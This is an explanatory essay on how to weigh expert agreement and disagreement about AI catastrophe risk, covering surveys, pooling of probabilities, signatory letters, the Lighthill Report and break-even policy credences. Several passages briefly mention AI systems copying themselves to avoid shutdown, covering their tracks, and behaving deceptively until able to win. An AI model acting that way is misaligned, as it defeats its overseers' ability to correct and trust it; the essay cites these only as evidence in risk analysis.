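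## What agreement and disagreement among experts show

The scientist who tripled their estimate to 1.8% still has colleagues who put it at 20%. No forecasting record can yet show which of them is right about alignment, so people often compare the experts with one another instead. How much the experts' agreement or disagreement shows depends on how they reached their opinions. Some people overlook this and conclude from disagreement that nobody knows anything, or from a letter signed by hundreds of scientists that the question is settled.

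### Two peers who disagree

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gave the best-known example of peers disagreeing in a 2007 paper. You and some friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. You work out in your head that everyone owes $43, and a friend who is as good at arithmetic as you are gets $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less sure of $43 and take $45 about as seriously.

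Elga calls this the equal-weight view and defends it with an argument about track records. Suppose you and your friend disagree about a hundred bills, and nobody ever checks them. If you may trust your own answer a little more each time, you may also conclude that you have been right more often and are therefore better at arithmetic. That would be absurd, because you have learned only that the two of you disagree.

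Thomas Kelly objected in 2005 that this leaves out the evidence itself. If each share really is $43 and you added correctly, you have a good reason for your answer and your friend doesn't have one for theirs. He also pointed out that whether people disagree can be an accident. A tyrant could produce unanimity by killing all the dissenters, without making the arguments any better or worse. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, and that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh your own reading of the evidence. The usual reply to his objection is that a wrong sum feels just like a correct one to the person doing it.

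Elga makes an exception for tangled disputes such as abortion, where opponents disagree about dozens of related questions and so rarely regard each other as peers. Hinton and LeCun are in much the same position, since they also disagree about how far language models understand what they write. Each can think the other is a great scientist but a poor judge of how hard alignment is. But anyone in a wide enough dispute can use this exception to discount an opponent's judgment.

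This debate is less useful to a bystander who can't add up the bill than it is to the diners. Kelly's advice is for whoever read the evidence correctly, and the bystander doesn't know who that is. On either view, the bystander should weigh the two experts' judgments by how reliable each expert seems.

Disagreement between experts is evidence about how reliable they are. Two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions disagree on 18% of them, while two who are right 60% of the time disagree on 48%. If Hinton calls a problem hard and LeCun calls it manageable, their disagreement is 2.7 times as likely if such experts are right 60% of the time as if they are right 90% of the time. A listener should therefore trust both of them less on this question, even though one of them will turn out to be right.

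### Turning two numbers into one

Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and another gives 0.01%. The simplest way to combine these estimates is to average them. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root.

Average: (20% + 0.01%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

Geometric mean of odds: √(0.25 × 0.0001) = 0.005, or about 0.5%

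The answers differ by a factor of twenty, although both rules treat the experts equally.

Averaging makes sense for a listener who thinks one of the two experts has understood the problem but doesn't know which. If 20% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the right figure, the average is about 10%. The sceptic's exact number then hardly matters, because the average would still be about 10% if the sceptic had said one in a million.

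The geometric mean makes sense for a listener who thinks both experts judged the same evidence with some error, and that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The result depends heavily on the sceptic's exact number. Changing that number to one in a million cuts the result from 0.5% to 0.05%, and changing it to zero makes the result zero. This is a weakness if the sceptic picked a small number just to mean "negligible".

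One clear technical advantage of the geometric mean is that a listener gets the same answer whether they pool the experts' probabilities before or after updating on a new test result. With averaging, the order can change the answer. If the result is four times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, pooling first gives 31% and updating each expert first gives 25%.

Geometric pooling has also tended to do better than simple averaging on questions with known answers, mostly about geopolitics. But those forecasters usually shared a basic understanding of how the world works. The worried expert and the sceptic here may disagree about what sort of thing an advanced AI will be, which is closer to the kind of disagreement that simple averaging suits. Anyone who reports only one of the two figures is choosing between these views of the disagreement and should say so.

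Under either rule, if two experts both say 80%, the pooled answer is 80%, so their agreement adds no confidence. That is right if they have read the same evidence. But if they both started at 50% and each found separate evidence, each has multiplied the odds by four. The listener should then multiply the odds by sixteen, which gives 94%.

### Hundreds who agree

How much a crowd adds depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error of typical size *s*, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average, which is the square of its typical error, is

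*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

For *m* independent experts, it would be *s*² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In May 2023, some 350 scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that the world should give priority to reducing the danger that AI wipes out humanity, as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If the correlation between signatories' errors is 0.3, their 350 judgments provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones (350 ÷ [1 + 349 × 0.3]).

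Nobody has measured that correlation, because nobody knows the right answer yet. At 0.05 the effective number would be 19, and at 0.6 it would be 1.7. The correlation is probably substantial, since the signatories had seen the same models and read many of the same arguments, and many had worked together. Geoffrey Irving and Christiano, for example, co-wrote a 2018 paper on making AI systems safe through debate. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and Christiano compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if development goes as fast as possible. These estimates are about different events, but even if both were about the same event, they would be weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

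Adding more names of the same kind barely helps. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 350 people to 100,000 raises the effective number of independent opinions from 3.31 to 3.33. Drawing the 350 in equal numbers from three communities with unrelated errors would help more, raising it to about ten. The 2025 signatories were varied, and included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, but most of them probably relied on the scientists for technical questions.

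The formula also treats a signature as an estimate, though a signature gives much less information. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could have sincerely signed the 2023 statement. Someone could sign the 2025 statement because the public hasn't consented to superintelligence, whatever they think about alignment. Neither list includes the people who read the text and declined to sign, so a reader can't tell whether most of those asked signed or only a small minority did.

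Whether experts formed their views independently matters less if the claim is only that some of them are worried. Before 2023, people could plausibly say that no serious AI researcher feared extinction. The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk refuted that claim, even if every other signatory was copying Hinton.

### Followers who choose their guru

In Goldman's example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, *r* = 1 and the effective number is one, however many disciples there are. A disciple is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio for that agreement is 1.

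David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that a disciple who follows a guru blindly may still have chosen that guru carefully. Suppose ten people independently choose between two gurus, and each has a 60% chance of picking the one who is right. If eight pick the same guru, the likelihood ratio in that guru's favour is 1.5⁶, or about 11. But if they chose the guru who was already famous, their choices weren't independent and the ratio falls towards 1. Coady's reply works best for people who knew several candidates well before choosing, such as doctoral students picking a supervisor.

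Lackey answers, in a 2013 paper on belief dependence, that people who rely on someone else's word often keep watching for signs that the source is unreliable, and would stop believing it if they found any. A scientist who accepted Hinton's argument, but would have found a flaw half the time if there was one, contributes a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Goldman could accept this, because such a scientist is not a disciple in his sense. Together the two replies show that most real cases lie between the guru's disciples and fully independent experts, so it helps to ask a scientist who agrees with Hinton what would have made them disagree.

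AI models' estimates of extinction risk are a good example of agreement with very little independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers were asked the same question about extinction and gave answers that clustered near 10%. The models had learned from much the same text, which includes many published human estimates. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the 241 answers would count as only 1.1 independent opinions.

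### What surveys of researchers find

People who run a survey choose whom to ask, so they at least know how many didn't answer. The largest survey to ask about alignment was run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

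Some respondents read a summary of Russell's King Midas argument, that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask and still not give them what they want. When asked how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI, 36% said harder and 21% said much harder. More than half also called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents generally didn't think that working on it was more valuable at the time than working on other problems.

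This is one of the few direct measurements of what researchers think about alignment difficulty, but it is narrower than it sounds. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) called the problem "the alignment problem", but they dropped that label from the published version. They were right to drop it, because Russell's argument is about stating objectives, and a system that hides its goals from its graders is a different problem. The answers also only compare alignment with other problems in AI. The same survey's forecast for AI solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis was 27 years, so that standard of comparison has since moved. Alignment could be harder than all of those problems and still be easier than respondents thought.

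AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about risk. The median answer was 5% for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with or without a 100-year limit. It was 10% when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause. The 5% and 10% figures can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. The gap is also smaller than it looks, since 47% of people gave at least 10% on the general question and 51% did on the one about control. The median jumped because so many people chose round numbers. A minority gave high figures, which raised the mean for the general question to 16.2%, so an advocate can truthfully quote either 5% or 16%.

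The question's wording affected dates far more. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, they gave 2116.

The largest effect of wording comes from a different survey, of the general public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reports that people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those asked for it as "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, answers in the organization's *FAQ* about its method that a researcher who means one in a million and rounds it would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar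 or slightly higher figures. These are good reasons to think that researchers are less suggestible than the public, but nobody seems to have asked them the "1 in X" version of the question.

Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to respond, but the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, most participants were paid, and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. The best evidence against the suspicion is that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, so activists probably did not produce the result. The median would also be the same without anyone who had studied the question, which is a reason not to treat it as expert opinion on alignment.

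Self-selection can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before hearing the speakers. The two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference from 16.2%, but most of it probably reflects who chose to come.

A University College London team got a different impression when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few mentioned an existential threat. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. The UCL result doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts result, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which 86% of AI Impacts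 respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern. In that survey, 55% also thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming "broad consensus in the field". Its evidence includes a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so 62% gave a lower chance.

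AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but doesn't appear to have published them. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. The two surveys used different questions, and people can want a slowdown for many reasons besides the difficulty of alignment.

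LEAP, the expert panel that underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, gave its risk estimates in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will directly cause one by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The chances of one by 2030 are 0.08% and 1%. Experts on both sides wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, while some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning one that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion.

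| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
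| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

These estimates concern three different events, though journalists often quote them as rival answers to one question. Like any p(doom), they also depend on much besides how hard alignment is.

### Concerned experts and sceptics argue for eight weeks

In the 2022 tournament, participants could earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why. For its study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The two groups read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

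Between the start and the end, the concerned participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change was not all due to argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

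The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

One reason cruxes do so little is that nobody can expect to be reassured on average. In an example from the study, a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't.

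0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average were below 25%, the person should already have lowered their estimate. A question like this is very informative by the study's standards, but four times out of five the answer makes the concerned person slightly more worried.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Many of the sceptics seem to have thought that severe harm from AI was possible eventually but unlikely this century.

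The study identifies four main sources of the remaining gap: disagreements about when AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the disagreement about goals is directly about alignment. All four reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out when humans arrived. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views, so the agent that covered its tracks on GitHub should have shifted them at least a little.

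Averaging 20% and 0.12% gives 10%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, but neither figure estimates what experts in general think. The institute recruited people because they disagreed, and it found the concerned ones through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community, which has long treated AI as a major danger. The institute's definition of catastrophe also leaves out some outcomes that concerned experts fear, such as AI taking control and leaving billions of people alive and prosperous but powerless.

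Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from hearing that their peers had changed their minds. The institute thinks they would mostly treat such changes as a sign of new information, which is reasonable. But the opinions of 11 people who learn from one another in this way should count for less than 11 independent opinions, and the same is probably true of the wider camps they came from.

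### Who enters the field and who stays away

Specialists and everyone else can hold different views without either side knowing more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young researchers put the risk from AI at 30% and the other 800 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. Half of the worried group and one in twenty of the others then go into alignment research. The alignment specialists now average 23% and the remaining researchers 8%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

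In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more worried than academics, which fits selection as well as it fits the idea that knowledge causes concern. Selection may also explain some of the pessimism among experts in the 2022 tournament. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes its finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect disaster may explain part of their estimates, though people could also have good reasons to worry about all three.

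Selection also makes experts look less worried. People who think advanced AI will probably kill everyone are less likely to spend their careers building it, so those who do build it are calmer as a group than all the people who considered the job. For a long time, academics also had a professional reason to stay quiet. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California where academic researchers were averse to speculating about advanced AI because their field had earned a bad reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. Their silence was therefore not good evidence that they were unconcerned.

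### Money, reputation and resignation

Employees of AI companies often own shares that would lose value if governments halted development. Warning of danger therefore goes against their financial interest, so they should be less likely to do it when the danger isn't real, which makes their warnings stronger evidence. Cynics reply that a company benefits from seeming to have built something powerful enough to end the world, and that strict rules would burden smaller rivals most. In February 2015 Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he helped to found OpenAI, which now aims to build superintelligence. Elon Musk has given a similar warning and has indicated that he builds AI because others would do it without him. Both men may be sincere, but they have given up little by issuing these warnings.

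The same doubt applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. A general slowdown would affect every company, so no signatory was asking their own employer to fall behind. American companies would presumably also keep their lead, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". But these interests don't explain everything. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that companies should start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

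Resigning requires a greater sacrifice than signing a public statement. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep such shares. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

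Others followed within two days. The Anthropic researcher who put the risk of extinction above 10% did so after Coxon's resignation, as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports. Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The timing shows that these people influenced one another's decisions to speak, but it does not show that they copied one another's beliefs. Still, they had seen the same models and talked to the same colleagues, so their errors are probably closely related. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, premise 4 of the argument for deference fails for many insiders, because their public statements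 understate their credences.

LeCun has interests too. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds the kind of AI he has long recommended in place of language models, so he gains if investors believe his design is more capable and easier to control. But he held these opinions for years before founding the company. Both he and Hinton also have reputations at stake, since each has often said publicly that the other is badly mistaken.

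Giving up a job or a fortune to give a warning is good evidence of sincerity and largely rules out the theory that the warning is advertising, but it is much weaker evidence that the warning is right. If 5,000 employees estimate the same risk with random errors that follow a bell curve, the most worried employee will typically be more than three standard deviations above the average. That person may well resign and become famous, whether the true risk is high or low. A hundred resignations from the same company would be harder to explain this way, especially if those who left had worked on different things and had not talked to one another first.

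## How policymakers can use expert statements

When experts disagree, a government may ask a respected outsider to judge between them. Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), which funded university research, did this in the early 1970s, when it was receiving more and more applications to study artificial intelligence. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, chose James Lighthill, an applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids who held Newton's former professorship at Cambridge.

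Lighthill had never worked on AI when he wrote the *Lighthill Report* (1973), in which he describes his task as saying how the field "appears to a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers. He sorted their work into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category B, which he called building robots, covered programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, for example by solving puzzles or conversing about toy blocks. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system.

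He thought categories A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, and that category B was failing. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets bigger. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, for example, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million of six. Programs could handle this only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

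The SRC published the report with replies. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and were already looking for ways around it. Since nobody could know how far these would work, he called Lighthill's doubts almost "an act of faith". Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without asking for their opinions. But Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill.

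John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific aim, studying problem solving in general, whether brains or machines do it. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed". He also admitted that many AI papers reported that a program had done something new without explaining how it worked.

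The SRC had good reason to look outside the field, because the specialists wanted its money. But Lighthill, the outsider it chose, wasn't neutral either. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong" one. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Anyone who knew this could have guessed his opinion of category B before he read any papers, so the opinion was weak evidence about AI.

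According to an overview published with the online copy of the report, British academics and the SRC suffered a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but Britain made no major new effort until after a review in 1982. The report may not have been the only cause, since American funders also lost patience with AI in the 1970s.

Lighthill's forecasts for the next 25 years look fairly good. Some respected scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he reported that most people who had studied the work thought even a general learning system was unrealistic before then. He also expected AI to split into specialities, and it largely did. But he wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using LeCun's neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Today's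 leading systems, general-purpose programs that converse and learn, are much closer to category B than to the narrow programs he preferred.

Lighthill could have been right about the dates and still given bad advice about funding. Even if general AI was certain to take more than 25 years, basic research might have been worth its modest cost. The council needed to compare that cost with what the research might achieve, and it could do so without settling when machines would match people.

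### The credence at which a precaution pays

The same is true of many precautions against an AI catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert an average loss of *L* in cases where a catastrophe would otherwise happen. It pays if the probability of catastrophe multiplied by *L* is greater than *C*, so

break-even credence = *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and another gives 20%. The government values the loss at $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and is considering two measures. A programme of independent testing would cost $50 billion and prevent one catastrophe in ten. A long halt to development would prevent half of them but cost $4 trillion, mostly from delays to new medicines and other benefits. All these figures are invented.

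| | Testing | Long halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.05 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Average loss averted if catastrophe would otherwise happen | $10 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Break-even credence | 0.5% | 8% |
| Net benefit if the chance is 1% | $0.05 trillion | −$3.5 trillion |
| Net benefit if the chance is 20% | $1.95 trillion | $6 trillion |

Both experts' estimates support testing, so the government can start it while they still disagree. Only one supports a halt, and pooling the estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the simple average (10.5%) supports a halt and the geometric mean of the odds (about 4.8%) doesn't. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a summary of a paper by the risk researcher Seth Baum, makes the general point that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability.

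How well a measure would work matters as much as how likely catastrophe is. If testing would prevent only one catastrophe in a hundred, its break-even credence, the probability of catastrophe above which it is worthwhile, rises to 5%, and the sceptical expert should oppose it. If a halt would let a less careful country take the lead, it might prevent only one catastrophe in five. Its break-even credence would then be 20%, and even the worried expert would be indifferent. Policymakers should therefore ask experts how likely catastrophe is and how well each measure would work.

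Policymakers also need the expert's probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing. A published p(doom) usually includes the expert's guess about what governments will do. An expert who gives 1% because they expect strict regulation has not given a reason to drop the regulation.

People can also agree on the probability and disagree about what to do. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. A legislator could find out by asking what probability would change the philosopher's mind. Someone who counts all future generations may consider the loss so great that even a probability close to zero would justify action, and then the dispute is mostly about values.

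Waiting for better evidence has a cost too. Suppose dangerous systems might arrive within a year, so that a halt starting a year from now would avert $40 trillion instead of $50 trillion. A government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right has a credence of 10.5%. Its options are worth, in trillions of dollars:

Halt now: 0.105 × 50 − 4 = 1.25

Wait, and learn which expert is right: 0.5 × (0.20 × 40 − 4) + 0.5 × 0 = 2

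Wait, and learn nothing: 0.105 × 40 − 4 = 0.2

If a year of research shows who is right, waiting is better, because the government can skip the halt if the sceptic is right. But waiting is the better choice overall only if the research has more than a 58% chance of settling the question. That seems optimistic, because the concerned experts and sceptics who debated in 2023 expected even their best test questions to narrow their disagreement only a little.

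### Testing the experts first

Some decisions do depend on a number that only experts can estimate. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for getting such numbers and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Scientists have used it to assess the danger from the volcano on Montserrat, among other things. It works like this:

1. An analyst writes ten or more test questions with numerical answers that the analyst knows, or soon will, and the experts don't.
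2. For each test question and each policy question, every expert gives three numbers: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below.
3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, based on how often the true answers fell where the expert said they would.
4. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
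5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, and scales the results so that the weights add up to 1. The final answer to each policy question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

To get the calibration score, the analyst uses the fact that an expert's three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *s* is the share that actually fell in an interval and *p* is the share that should have, the mismatch is

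*I* = sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

With *N* test questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*NI*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose Dora and Emil each answer 20 test questions. For a well-calibrated expert, the expected numbers of true answers in the four intervals are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

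| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.97 | 0.012 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

Emil's higher information score means his ranges are roughly three times narrower than Dora's. But the true answer fell outside them eight times, when it should have done so about twice, so he loses nearly all his weight, and a Nobel Prize would not change that. With a typical cut-off of 0.05, he would lose all of it.

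Alignment researchers could answer many test questions, because AI companies and outside evaluators keep running new experiments. An analyst could ask them to predict in what percentage of runs a company's next model will interfere with a shutdown mechanism after being plainly told not to, or how many of 50 deliberately planted faults an auditing team will find. Experts would have to submit their answers before anyone ran the experiments.

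The method can't establish who is right about systems far more capable than people, since nobody knows those answers yet. An expert could earn a high weight by understanding today's models and still be wrong about their successors. If the pessimists are right that a deceptive system will behave well until it can win, the expert who best predicts test results might be the most misled. Checking how often experts' 90% ranges contain the right answer also can't show whether someone who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe should have said 0.01%.

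Experts can also overlook dangers that nobody has thought to ask them about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) say they think this is the main limitation of current risk analysis, and they blame it partly on people's tendency to predict future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios as part of estimating the risk.

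Cooke's method is still useful for parts of the problem, such as estimating how often tests will miss a hidden fault in the next generation of models. The government in the earlier example needs an estimate like that to judge whether testing would prevent one catastrophe in ten.

Legislators usually just invite famous witnesses. In July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who all take the risk of catastrophe seriously. LeCun testified to a different committee two months later. A senator who attended only the first hearing could have thought the experts agreed. Inviting LeCun to that hearing would have corrected the impression, but it wouldn't have shown how reliable the four men were.

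Hearings let legislators ask for reasons and follow up on weak answers, which Cooke's questionnaires aren't designed for. A committee could get some of the benefits of both by asking each witness for ten dated, numerical predictions before the hearing, then publishing the scores a year later.

### Whether extinction probabilities belong in policy

The break-even calculation needs a credence, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any existing estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction. They don't object to companies or individuals using such estimates, but they think a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that an expert's guess doesn't provide it.

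They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can count past car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers", which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

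They think a good track record wouldn't solve the problem, because scoring rules barely penalise people for exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that to be 95% sure the first would get the better score, you would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

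These figures are for two forecasters who answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. So a tournament could in principle identify people who habitually say 1% when they should say 0.1%. But it couldn't detect similar errors about one-in-a-million risks, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

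Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. They say worried people are more likely to enter the field. They also point out that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has a reason to report the higher end. They think governments should instead choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk.

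One reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also suggested that a policy meant to suit a range of estimates should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

A government relies on probabilities even if it doesn't write them down. If it accepts the invented costs above and rejects the halt because the risk is too small, it is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 8%. Calling the risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but it is vaguer and harder to check. Someone who writes down 1% can say in advance what would raise it to 5%, such as a model escaping its developer's control for a week, and other people can check whether they revise the estimate if that happens.

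Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. This is reasonable for most products, but not for airliners, which Russell uses as his model for regulating advanced AI. Anyone who thinks a mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk will want developers to bear more of the burden of proof.

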